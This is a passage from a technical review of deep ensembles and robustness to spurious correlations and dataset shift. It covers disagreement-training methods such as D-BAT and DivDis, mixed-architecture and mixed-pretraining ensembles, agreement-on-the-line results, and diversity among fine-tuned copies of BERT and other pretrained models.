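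*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, varied how easy the shortcut was to learn. Hidayat placed digits on photographic backgrounds and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so a network could memorize the backgrounds and ignore the digits. After the backgrounds were shuffled between digits, a single network trained with four backgrounds per digit was right on 37.5% of images, and an ensemble of eight on 42.1%. With eight backgrounds per digit, the figures were 71.3% and 88.4%. With 32 or more, single networks exceeded 91%. Ensembling helped most when the shortcut was neither very easy nor very hard to learn. This is student work on one small network, and the largest gain fell from 17.1 to 5.3 percentage points when the networks were trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers.

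### Training members to disagree

If different seeds don't lead to different features, the training objective can be changed to encourage them. Two methods from 2022 do this using unlabelled images in which the features predict different labels, such as zeros above trucks. They train the members to fit the training data but disagree on the unlabelled images, much like Rosenfeld and Garg's critics.

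Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced D-BAT in *Agree to Disagree: Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability*. It trains one network in the ordinary way, keeps it fixed, and trains a new one to minimize

error on the training labels + *α* × average of −log(*d*) over the unlabelled images

With two labels, *d* is the chance that the networks would give different labels if each sampled its label from its own probabilities. If both put 90% on "car", *d* is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the new network instead puts 90% on "truck", *d* is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. The weight *α* sets how much disagreement counts relative to fitting the training labels.

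Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a minimal case with two binary features that always match in training. If the original network uses one feature and the unlabelled data contain only examples where the features conflict, the best new network uses the other feature.

Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, trains one network with several heads, which are final layers that each give their own answer. All heads train together to minimize

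sum of the heads' errors on the training labels + *λ*₁ × dependence between each pair of heads + *λ*₂ × imbalance in each head's answers

The last two terms, dependence and imbalance, use the unlabelled images. Dependence measures how well one head's answers predict another's, and is zero if they are statistically unrelated. Lee, Yao and Finn call it mutual information, but it differs from the mutual information used to measure diversity in earlier sections. Here a low value means more diversity. The imbalance term discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled image the same label. After training, a person labels the images on which the heads differ most (16 by default), and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right.

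### Birds, digits and tissue slides

Waterbirds is an image dataset that places land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. The background normally matches the bird in 95% of training images. Lee, Yao and Finn removed the mismatched images, so the background predicted every training label. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

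An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. Applying DivDis's selection step to the ordinary ensemble and keeping its better member raised the score only to 36.0%. The low score therefore came from the members themselves, not from how the ensemble combined their answers. Neither member had learned to recognize the birds well enough without the matching background.

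DivDis had a smaller advantage when the training data included exceptions to the shortcut. With settings tuned for worst-group accuracy, it scored 85.6% on the original Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% for Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on the images it first got wrong. On a celebrity-face dataset, DivDis scored 55.0% and Just Train Twice 81.1%. DivDis did better than Just Train Twice on both datasets when the researchers tuned for average accuracy, which doesn't require knowing which images break the shortcut.

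A single network can also use exceptions to the shortcut without unlabelled data. Kumar (2026) found in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that small changes to an image flip a trained network's answer much more often when the image breaks the shortcut. Giving such images more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The method depends on the training data containing some exceptions.

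Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with two kinds of unlabelled data, one like the test data and one clearly different from it. The different data consisted of objects from other classes for the joined images, and slides from another hospital for Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two networks.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, different unlabelled data |
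|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds, with exceptions | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

On the digit tasks, an ordinary network did little better than guessing, while D-BAT produced a network that used the other half of the image. DivDis did similarly well on the digit-and-vehicle images (over 75%) and on Camelyon17 (90.4%). On Office-Home, which contains pictures of household and office objects in several styles, D-BAT raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 51.1%, a gain within the variation between runs.

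The researchers used labelled images with random digits to choose the better network on the digit tasks. The results therefore show that one member found a useful feature, but an operator would still need labels to identify that member. When there are only two possible labels, two members that always disagree can never both be wrong. A low joint failure rate is then easy to achieve, but it is of little use without a way to choose between the answers.

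Disagreement can still be a sign that inputs are unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as D-BAT's unlabelled data, and tested them on unfamiliar objects from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles gave many answers with over 90% confidence, while D-BAT gave most of its answers with less than 70%. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for the ordinary ensembles.

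### What the unlabelled images must contain

Lee, Yao and Finn, who developed DivDis, point out that disagreement alone isn't evidence of a new feature, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every image but use the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues, who developed the other method, reply that DivDis uses the wrong measure of diversity because it would count two such classifiers as having none, although they never agree.

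Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, show that the better measure depends on how often the shortcut gives the right label on the unlabelled data. If the shortcut is always wrong, a correct classifier disagrees with it on every image, which D-BAT rewards. DivDis penalizes that classifier, because its answers are perfectly predictable from the shortcut's. If the shortcut is right half the time, a correct classifier's answers are unrelated to it, which DivDis rewards, but D-BAT still pushes for disagreement on the half where the shortcut is right. On the digit-and-vehicle images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the data moved away from a method's best case. If the shortcut is right on all of the unlabelled images, disagreement can't help separate it from the correct feature. An operator without labels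 usually won't know how often the shortcut is right.

Even suitable data don't guarantee that any member will be right. Suppose two shifted images both show trucks. One classifier answers "truck, car", another "car, truck" and a third "car, car". No two of them agree on more than one image, yet none gets more than one right. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that, with two labels and *n* shifted images, there can be 2*n* − 1 classifiers that do no better than guessing, even though no two agree on more than half of the images.

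Adding members didn't solve the problem in practice. On a version of Waterbirds where the shortcut has no exceptions, D-BAT's best member had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether the ensemble had two, three, four or five members. That test used the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining. The best choice did 10 to 20 points better than the second-best across the datasets and methods tested, but which choice was best varied, and ImageNet accuracy didn't reliably predict it. Disagreement training therefore still depends on the network's tendency to find the right feature once the shortcut no longer satisfies the objective.

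Pagliardini and colleagues describe other ways D-BAT can fail. A new network can learn to tell unlabelled images from training images and change its answers only on the unlabelled ones, without learning a new feature for the original task. If the original network was already right on the unlabelled images, strong pressure to disagree makes the new one wrong. The best value of *α* ranged from one millionth to 1 across their experiments, so the method needs careful tuning.

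### Several hypotheses at test time

In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to networks that keep changing after deployment. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network on unlabelled test images, often by making its predictions more confident. The researchers ran one such method with five seeds on ImageNet images with severe zoom blur. The average entropy of the predictions ended between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so entropy gave almost no indication of which runs were more accurate.

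Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the network at once and average their predictions. They found that copies adapted independently tended to follow similar paths, so they added terms to the objective that push the copies apart. The full method improved on earlier ones by 1–4% across several difficult settings. When a vision transformer adapted to one image at a time, averaging alone gained 2.23% over the best earlier method, so it may account for much of the full method's improvement.

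Shared components make collapse more likely. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) argues that separate heads on a frozen network can make nearly the same decisions even if their weights differ, because they share the same features, labels and objective. Its remedy is again to train the heads to agree on clean, familiar data and differ elsewhere.

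Training ensemble members to differ works better in some settings than in others. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained members to differ in which examples they represent as similar. On shifted images, simple classifiers built on the members' combined features did substantially better than those built on an ordinary ensemble's features. For language models, Yunis tried several versions of this objective, as well as objectives that made members' predictions differ or gave some words more weight. None of the resulting ensembles predicted out-of-distribution text better than an ordinary ensemble whose members differed only by chance.

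## Ensembles that mix architectures, training methods and data

Training objectives that push ensemble members apart need suitable unlabelled images and careful tuning. A mixed ensemble needs neither, because its members already differ in more than their random seeds. The most detailed comparison of these differences uses ordinary ImageNet photographs. Tests under dataset shift are fewer and harder to interpret.

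### From a new seed to a new dataset

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained or collected 82 ImageNet classifiers and paired each with the same base model, a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy. They sorted the classifiers by how much their training differed from the base model's. The smallest change was a new random seed, followed by new hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), a new architecture, a new training objective and finally a new training dataset.

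A more accurate partner would improve the average even if it added no diversity. The main analysis therefore keeps only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, about 50 of the 82. For each pair, the researchers measured how often exactly one of the two models was right. This share is lower than the disagreement rate, because it leaves out images on which the models give different wrong answers. It also determines joint failure:

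joint failure rate = average error rate − half the share on which exactly one is right

The error correlations below follow from this formula and the published accuracies.

| Partner differs in | Models | Exactly one right | Error correlation | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 8.5% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.77 | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 | 77.5–79.7% |
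| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.66 | 77.9–78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 0.37–0.65 | 79.7–83.4% |

The base model's best partner was ALIGN, a network trained to match web images with their accompanying text. ALIGN alone was right on 75.5% of images, slightly fewer than the base model, but the pair reached 83.4%. Both models were wrong on about 12.5% of images, compared with 19.4% for the two seeds. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 6%.

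The ranking holds for the group averages but not for every model. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet differed more from the base model (14.7%) than either model in the training-objective group did. That group has only two models, too few to support a firm ranking, and one of them also has a different architecture. The groups are also nested, since a new dataset usually came with a new architecture and new hyperparameters, and the models that differed most tended to have both a new objective and a new dataset.

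### The effect of training on ImageNet's labels

The dataset group has the widest range. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled collection related to ImageNet, differed from the base model no more than many new architectures did. ALIGN and CLIP, both trained on captioned images, differed the most when used "zero-shot". A zero-shot model picks the class whose written name best matches the picture, without any training on ImageNet's labels.

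The appendix to Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' paper includes these models and others both with and without such training. BiT is a useful comparison because it learned from ordinary labels rather than captions, on a collection of 300 million images called JFT. The table gives each model's error correlation with the base model, calculated with the version of the formula for unequal error rates.

| Model | Learned from | No training on ImageNet labels | After training on ImageNet labels |
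|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Labelled images | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, small | Captioned images | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| CLIP, large | Captioned images | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| ALIGN | Captioned images | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In all four cases, training on ImageNet's labels made the model's errors more like the base model's, even where it changed only the linear head, the last layer, which turns features into answers. BiT was as different from the base model as the caption-trained networks were, so low error correlation doesn't seem to require a new training objective. Training on separate data, without ImageNet's labels, may be enough. The comparison is rough because ImageNet training also raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points, and error correlation doesn't fully adjust for that.

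Training on ImageNet's labels still made the large CLIP model a better backup for the base model. The two models' joint failure rate fell from 12.8% to 11.0% because the large model's error rate fell from 23.4% to 15.0%.

### Which member wins the average

When exactly one model is right, the averaged prediction usually matches that of the more confident model. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that two ResNet-50 networks with different seeds had similar confidence on images that only one of them got right. CLIP and ResNet-50 differed more, and each was more confident than the other on the images that it alone got right. CLIP did better on human-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects.

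This helps to explain ALIGN's large gain. If averaging changes nothing on images where both models are right or both are wrong, the published accuracies imply that it gave the correct answer on about 60% of the images that only one model classified correctly for two seeds, and about 80% for ResNet-50 and ALIGN. ResNet-50 and ALIGN also had more of these images.

It is unclear how much of this would hold under dataset shift. The researchers had to rescale each model's confidence to get the best results from averaging, and confidence becomes less reliable on shifted data. The paper and its appendix include no tests of the pairs on shifted images. The closest test used Pascal VOC, another photograph collection, but the researchers trained new linear heads on that data. They mention a dermatology study by Roy and colleagues (2022), in which mixing objectives and datasets improved out-of-distribution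 performance.

### Different architectures on corrupted images

Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) tested mixed architectures under shift directly in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*. They trained a pool of up to 400 networks with different architectures, then built an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever network most reduced the ensemble's loss on validation images. One version of the method drew the architectures at random, while the other evolved them by making small changes to architectures that had already worked well together.

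All the networks learned from the same images, so none of their diversity came from the data. The table shows the error rates of ten-network ensembles on clean images and at two levels of corruption.

| What varied | CIFAR-10: clean | Medium | Severe | CIFAR-100: clean | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.2% | 25.9% | 43.3% | 28.8% | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| Learning rate and regularization | 8.1% | 25.0% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
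| Depth and width | 8.0% | 24.1% | 42.1% | 28.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% |
| Internal design, random | 8.0% | 22.5% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 48.9% | 61.3% |
| Internal design, evolved | 7.7% | 21.5% | 34.9% | 28.4% | 48.5% | 60.7% |

On clean images, varying the architecture made almost no difference. Under severe corruption, ensembles of random architectures beat ensembles of mixed hyperparameters by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on CIFAR-100. Varying only depth and width helped much less, so the gain depends on how the architectures differ.

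The gain didn't necessarily come from diversity, however. For the corrupted tests, every ensemble in the table except the seed-only one was selected on corrupted validation images. The corruption types differed from those in the test, but they included speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which resemble some of the test corruptions. A pool of many designs, unlike a pool with one, gives the selection step a chance to find networks that are individually good with noisy or blurred images.

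A second experiment, with ensembles of three networks on CIFAR-10, suggests that this matters a great deal. Under severe corruption, an ensemble of the single design with the best validation loss had an error of 46.3%. Choosing the single design on corrupted validation images instead reduced the error to 37.1%, and a random search over mixed designs reduced it to 32.5%. Choosing a better design and repeating it with three seeds therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the total improvement.

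Direct measurements of diversity support the same conclusion. Zaidi and colleagues divided the disagreement rate by the members' average error. On CIFAR-10 this ratio was about 0.95 for mixed designs, but one fixed design matched it and another reached 0.93. The fixed design chosen by random search was clearly less diverse, at 0.82. The researchers attribute their method's success to diversity, and they show that it can perform better even when its average member is weaker. Selecting the best ten seeds of one design narrowed but did not close the gap on a small version of ImageNet. Some of the benefit probably comes from members complementing one another, but the extra disagreement is small.

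In tests on unfamiliar classes, ensembles with varied designs made less confident predictions than deep ensembles on random noise, but about equally confident predictions on house numbers.

### Different pretraining on shifted photographs

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, kept the architecture fixed and varied the pretraining, the broad training before a network learns a specific task. They started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on all of JFT and made 244 "experts" by training it further on different slices of JFT. They then selected the experts whose features best suited ImageNet, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and combined the ones that worked best together.

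The comparison ensemble came from a single pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned many times with different hyperparameters. The experts were slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. On the shifted versions, which included corrupted images, drawings, re-collected photographs and video frames, they were 2.2 points more accurate on average and better on all but one. The benefit therefore grew under shift. But the experiment measured accuracy, so the gain could come from experts being individually more robust as well as from their making different mistakes.

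It also doesn't isolate the pretraining data. On 19 small tasks with 1,000 training examples each, Mustafa and colleagues compared more sources of diversity:

| Source of diversity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seeds in fine-tuning | 74.9% |
| Hyperparameters in fine-tuning | 75.6% |
| Seeds in pretraining | 76.5% |
| Slices of the pretraining data | 76.4% |
| Seeds and slices in pretraining | 76.8% |

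Networks pretrained on the same data with different seeds did as well as networks pretrained on different slices of one collection. These tests did not involve shift, and such slices differ much less than ImageNet and the captioned images used to train CLIP. The ImageNet comparison had no ensemble that varied only the pretraining seed, so the 2.2-point gain is evidence for varied pretraining in general rather than varied data in particular.

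Mixing network sizes added little. Experts with 18, 34 and 50 layers averaged 76.8%, compared with 76.4% for 50-layer experts alone, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When the researchers selected from a pool of about 2,000 networks, they found no clear relation between the number of network types in an ensemble and its accuracy. Picking pretrained networks at random also hurt performance, because poorly suited members lowered the average.

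### Different representations and different answers

More recent networks differ considerably in how they represent images. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP with a vision transformer trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k and with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. For each test image, they found the 50 ImageNet training images that each network represented as most similar to it, then measured how much CLIP's list overlapped with the other two.

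This measure compares representations, not answers, and two networks can group images differently but still both label a photograph a swan. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had already found that a standard measure of similarity between representations poorly predicted whether two models made the same errors.

The overlap is somewhat related to whether the networks answer correctly. Ma and colleagues added a linear head to each network and examined 10,000 images. All three networks were right on 24.1% of images where the lists overlapped by less than 10%, and on 68.3% where the overlap was at least 40%. These figures don't separate images that one network got wrong from images that all three got wrong, so they can't give a joint failure rate.

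A small network can predict the overlap from one model's representation alone, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.75. A predictor that used only CLIP's representation could also estimate the overlap among three other networks, with a correlation of 0.58. Networks therefore seem to disagree on some images regardless of which networks are compared.

Under shift, the prediction held up on ImageNetV2 (0.71 to 0.72) but was weaker on drawings and other renditions (0.51) and under the heaviest noise (0.39). These figures measure how predictable the overlap is, so the average overlap could rise or fall without changing them. In three illustrated examples, the networks' lists diverged as noise increased, which suggests a trend, but three examples are far too few to establish one.

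### How often a weaker model rescues a stronger one

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, offer a reason to expect little from mixing conventional ImageNet models. Their central quantity is the dominance probability, the share of images that the weaker of two models gets right and the stronger gets wrong. For anyone who wants a backup, it is the share of images on which the weaker model could rescue the stronger one:

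joint failure rate = stronger model's error rate − dominance probability

Among 66 ImageNet models with accuracies from 21% to 83%, every pair had a dominance probability (the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger model gets wrong) below 9%, and 76% of pairs were below 5%. If the stronger model misclassifies 20% of images and the dominance probability is 5%, the weaker model gets only a quarter of those images right, and both models are wrong on 15% of all images.

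Mania and Sra use this pattern to explain why accuracies before and after a shift fall near a line. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The first gap in accuracy comes from images that only the two stronger models get right, and the second from images that only the strongest gets right. If a shift changes the size of both groups by a similar factor, the ratio between the gaps stays about the same, and the three points stay close to a line.

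For a shift as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, they prove that the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Without the ordering, a shift of the same size can move it much further, to 16.3 points away in their example of three models with independent errors. The ordering alone isn't enough either, since a large enough shift could enlarge one group of images and eliminate the other.

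The same data limit how much a backup can improve under this shift. Mania and Sra measured how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred for any three of the 66 models. Except when all three models were right or all three were wrong, each combination's share on ImageNetV2 was at most 1.38 times its ImageNet share plus 0.8 percentage points. The dominance event covers two of these combinations, because the third model may be right or wrong. A dominance probability of 5% on ImageNet can therefore rise to at most 1.38 × 5 + 2 × 0.8 = 8.5% on ImageNetV2.

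If the stronger model's error rises from 20% to 32%, a typical increase for ImageNetV2, joint failure rises from 15% to at least 23.5%. The weaker model is then correct on at most 27% of the stronger model's errors, compared with 25% before. The diversity from mixing architectures persists under this shift but doesn't grow enough to offset the extra errors. This agrees with earlier results that pairs with different architectures follow the common agreement line and that random mixed ensembles show no effective robustness.

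Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP was an exception because it was unusually accurate on ImageNetV2 for its ImageNet accuracy. Later results support this guess. The figures of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues imply dominance probabilities of about 11% for the base model paired with zero-shot ALIGN or the large zero-shot CLIP, above the highest value among the 66 earlier models. For the vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, the probability is 6.4%, well within the earlier range. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found the highest dominance probabilities in zero-shot CLIP and a partly fine-tuned BiT, the two models that also had the highest effective robustness. However, the two properties do not always rise together. A CLIP model with a head trained on ImageNet had no effective robustness, but it differed from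 other models slightly more than a fully fine-tuned BiT that had a little.

On ordinary images, changing the architecture lowers the error correlation from about 0.76 to between 0.60 and 0.71, while training on separate data without ImageNet's labels lowers it to about 0.4. The ranking is less certain under shift. Varying the architecture added several points of accuracy on corrupted images, largely through the choice of robust designs, but none of these experiments measured how often a model like CLIP and an ImageNet-trained model fail together on shifted images. However correlated their errors are, two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is, so including a model that stays accurate after a shift limits how often both fail.

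## Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Pretraining several models on different data is expensive, so people often fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model, training each further on a narrower task. The copies usually start with the same weights, apart from a new linear head, yet disagreement more than doubled on ObjectNet among the networks that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned this way. If fine-tuning changes little besides the head, the copies might instead all respond to unfamiliar inputs in the same way. Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the copies share besides the pretrained weights and on how much they train after pretraining.

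### Varying the head, the data order or the data

Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, varied one source of randomness at a time. Their main image experiments used CLIP, the network trained on captioned images. They kept its features frozen and trained only a linear head. The copies differed in one of three ways:

- **Starting head:** each copy's head began with its own random weights.
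- **Data order:** the heads began with the same weights and trained on the same images in different orders.
- **Data subset:** the heads began with the same weights, but each trained on its own random 10% of the images.

The researchers stopped training at different points to get copies with a range of accuracies. They then plotted accuracy and agreement before and after each shift, as Baek and colleagues had done for networks trained from scratch.

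On most shifts, all three sets of copies produced straight lines. When the starting heads differed, the agreement line nearly matched the accuracy line, so agreement fell under the shift as accuracy did. When only the data order or subset varied, the agreement line stayed much closer to the diagonal, where agreement is the same before and after the shift. Those copies became less accurate but mostly kept agreeing with one another.

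This matters when one copy serves as a backup for the other. Suppose two copies are each 60% accurate after a shift but agree on 90% of inputs. Each is wrong on 40% of inputs and they disagree on only 10%, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 30%, or on 35% if one of them is right whenever they disagree. If agreement had also fallen to 60%, they would give the same wrong answer on at most 20% of inputs, and possibly on none.

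Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers suggests why the starting head matters so much, a result for which Saxena and colleagues offer no theory. If weights for features rare in training stay near their random starting values, then heads that started with the same values will respond alike when a shift makes those features common, while heads that started with different values will not. On this account, much of the added disagreement comes from the random starting values rather than from differences in what the copies learned about the task.

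### What the prediction errors measure

The published figures measure this effect indirectly. Like Baek and colleagues, Saxena and colleagues used the agreement line to predict each copy's accuracy after the shift. They reported the mean absolute percentage error of the predictions, which is relative to the copy's actual accuracy. If a copy is 60% accurate and the prediction is 69%, the error is 15%.

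They ran the same comparison on two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, but fine-tuned all of the weights. They trained GPT-2 to find answers to questions in Wikipedia passages, and the shifted tests used Amazon reviews and Reddit posts instead. They trained OPT on MNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shifted test for OPT was SNLI, which has the same task but different sentences.

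| What varied between copies | CLIP on CIFAR-10-C | GPT-2 on Amazon reviews | GPT-2 on Reddit | OPT on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting head | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Data order | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Data subset | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

A large percentage error here means that agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, not that the models often disagreed or failed together. The plots show that these errors arose because agreement stayed too high when the copies shared a starting head.

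Even with different starting heads, agreement was unreliable under some corruptions. Most of the 14.64% average error came from three kinds of noise and one kind of blur, for which the agreement points did not lie close to a line and the errors ranged from 37% to 66%. Without those four corruptions, the average error was 5.44%.

The choice of what to vary mattered even more on Office-Home, which contains pictures of household and office objects. When the copies were trained on product pictures and tested on the other three styles, the average error in predicted accuracy was about 14% with different starting heads, 110% with different data orders and 93% with different data subsets. An average above 100% means some predictions were more than double the true accuracy.

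### Several base models, and models without fine-tuning

Saxena and colleagues also combined language models that started from different pretrained models. They fine-tuned 11 models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, each with between about 100 million and 7 billion weights. Two of them, Alpaca and Vicuna, are themselves fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so the set includes fewer than 11 separately pretrained models.

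All the models fell on one accuracy line, and the agreement line for pairs nearly matched it, even when the two members came from different base models. Saxena and colleagues had thought that models with different pretraining might agree too little, or that agreement might depend on how similar their pretraining text was, and either could have disrupted the linear pattern in agreement. Predictions based on these pairs and on copies with different heads were off by only 3.6% on both Amazon reviews and Reddit. Image models pretrained on different data often fall on different accuracy lines, and the researchers suspect that the language models shared one because their pretraining text was more uniform.

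Two base models can agree less often than two copies of one model, both before and after the shift, and still fall on the same line, at a lower point. The result therefore concerns how agreement changes under a shift, not its level.

The relation did not hold without fine-tuning. The researchers took versions of OLMo-7B, an open language model, from different points in its pretraining and had them answer questions without further training. Accuracy before the shift only weakly predicted accuracy after it, and agreement before and after the shift had no clear linear relation either. Agreement therefore couldn't predict accuracy, but this result doesn't show whether the versions became more or less alike under the shift.

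### One hundred copies of BERT

An agreement rate for a whole test set can hide large differences in agreement between kinds of input. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found such differences among 100 copies of BERT, each fine-tuned on MNLI for three passes through the data. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples.

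On ordinary MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526, some of which are probably mislabeled.

The fine-tuned models already made similar predictions before any shift. Each was wrong on about 16% of examples, but two of them disagreed on only 6.9%, whereas image networks trained from scratch often have disagreement rates close to their error rates. A typical pair must have been wrong together on at least 12.5% of examples, compared with 2.6% if their errors had been independent, so the correlation between their errors was at least 0.74.

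The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS has only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow", so guessing would score 50%. The table covers the pairs on which this shortcut fails.

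| Sentence pairs | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five kinds together | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The best and worst copies disagreed on 66% of the swapped-sentence pairs, although their MNLI scores were within 1.2 points of each other. But the copies were still often wrong on the same pairs. The average copy was wrong on 81% of them, so two average copies must both have been wrong on at least 62%. Because only 19% of all the copies' answers were right, the majority could have been right on at most 38% of the pairs, so a majority vote of all 100 copies would also have been wrong on at least 62%.

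On passive sentences, the copies instead disagreed less than on MNLI. An average copy got 1% of them right, so two average copies could disagree on only about 2% of sentence pairs, compared with 6.9% on MNLI, and gave the same wrong answer on about 98%. Part of the drop in disagreement may come from HANS having two labels instead of three. The same 100 copies thus differed widely on one kind of sentence and hardly at all on another, and their MNLI scores did not distinguish the two cases.

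McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many solutions that fit the training data equally well. They also guess that the copies would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately. Because they changed the head and the data order together, their experiment can't separate their effects.

### Staying near the pretrained weights

Training is like a walk through a landscape, where each position is a setting of all the network's weights and the height is its error. Low regions are called basins. To test whether two networks are in the same basin, researchers blend their weights in gradually changing proportions. If all the blends are accurate, no ridge separates the two networks.

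Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, applied this test to image networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on smaller datasets. Copies of one pretrained network stayed in one basin, even though each copy began with a new random head and all its weights could change. Ensembles of five such copies were 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate than ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs.

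The researchers then tried to get more diversity out of one pretrained network with snapshot ensembles. This method fine-tunes a network, raises the learning rate so that the weights move away, lowers it again so that they settle, and saves the result as the next member. The size of the push turned out to matter:

- **A weak push** left the members so close together that averaging them hardly helped.
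- **A moderate push** produced more varied members within the basin, and the ensemble was often as good as one made from independent fine-tuning runs, or better.
- **A strong push** drove the members out of the basin. Each new member was less accurate than the last, and the ensemble got worse as it grew.

Leaving the basin hurt performance because the networks lost what they had gained from pretraining, and the target datasets were too small to replace it. Networks outside the basin were more diverse but individually weaker.

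StarSSE, a method from Sadrtdinov and colleagues, starts every later member from the first fine-tuned network instead of from the previous member, so the members don't drift steadily farther away. On SUN-397, a dataset of scenes, five independent fine-tunings of one network reached 62.2%, ordinary snapshots 63.6%, StarSSE 64.2%, and the ensemble with separate pretraining 64.7%. On most other tests, StarSSE recovered less of the gap between independent fine-tuning and separate pretraining, and it never closed the gap completely.

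These are in-distribution accuracies, so they don't show how the members' disagreement changes under a shift. Work on weight averaging suggests that operators don't always need more disagreement. The weights of copies in the same basin can be averaged into a single network, known as a model soup. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that a soup is usually slightly less accurate than the ensemble on familiar data but more robust to shifts, even though a single network has no members to disagree.

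Copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model don't always end up in one basin. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a test by Juneja and colleagues (2022) on the 100 copies of BERT. The copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences were in a separate basin from those that failed badly. The first group used sentence structure, while the second relied on something close to a list of the words present. Three passes of fine-tuning, with different heads and data orders, were enough to lead copies of one model to adopt different strategies.

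### Small additions to a shared network

Several recent methods save memory by sharing most of a network (the backbone) among ensemble members. Each member adds only a small part of its own, such as a head, a set of scaling factors or an adapter. These methods show which kinds of difference remain when members share nearly all of their features.

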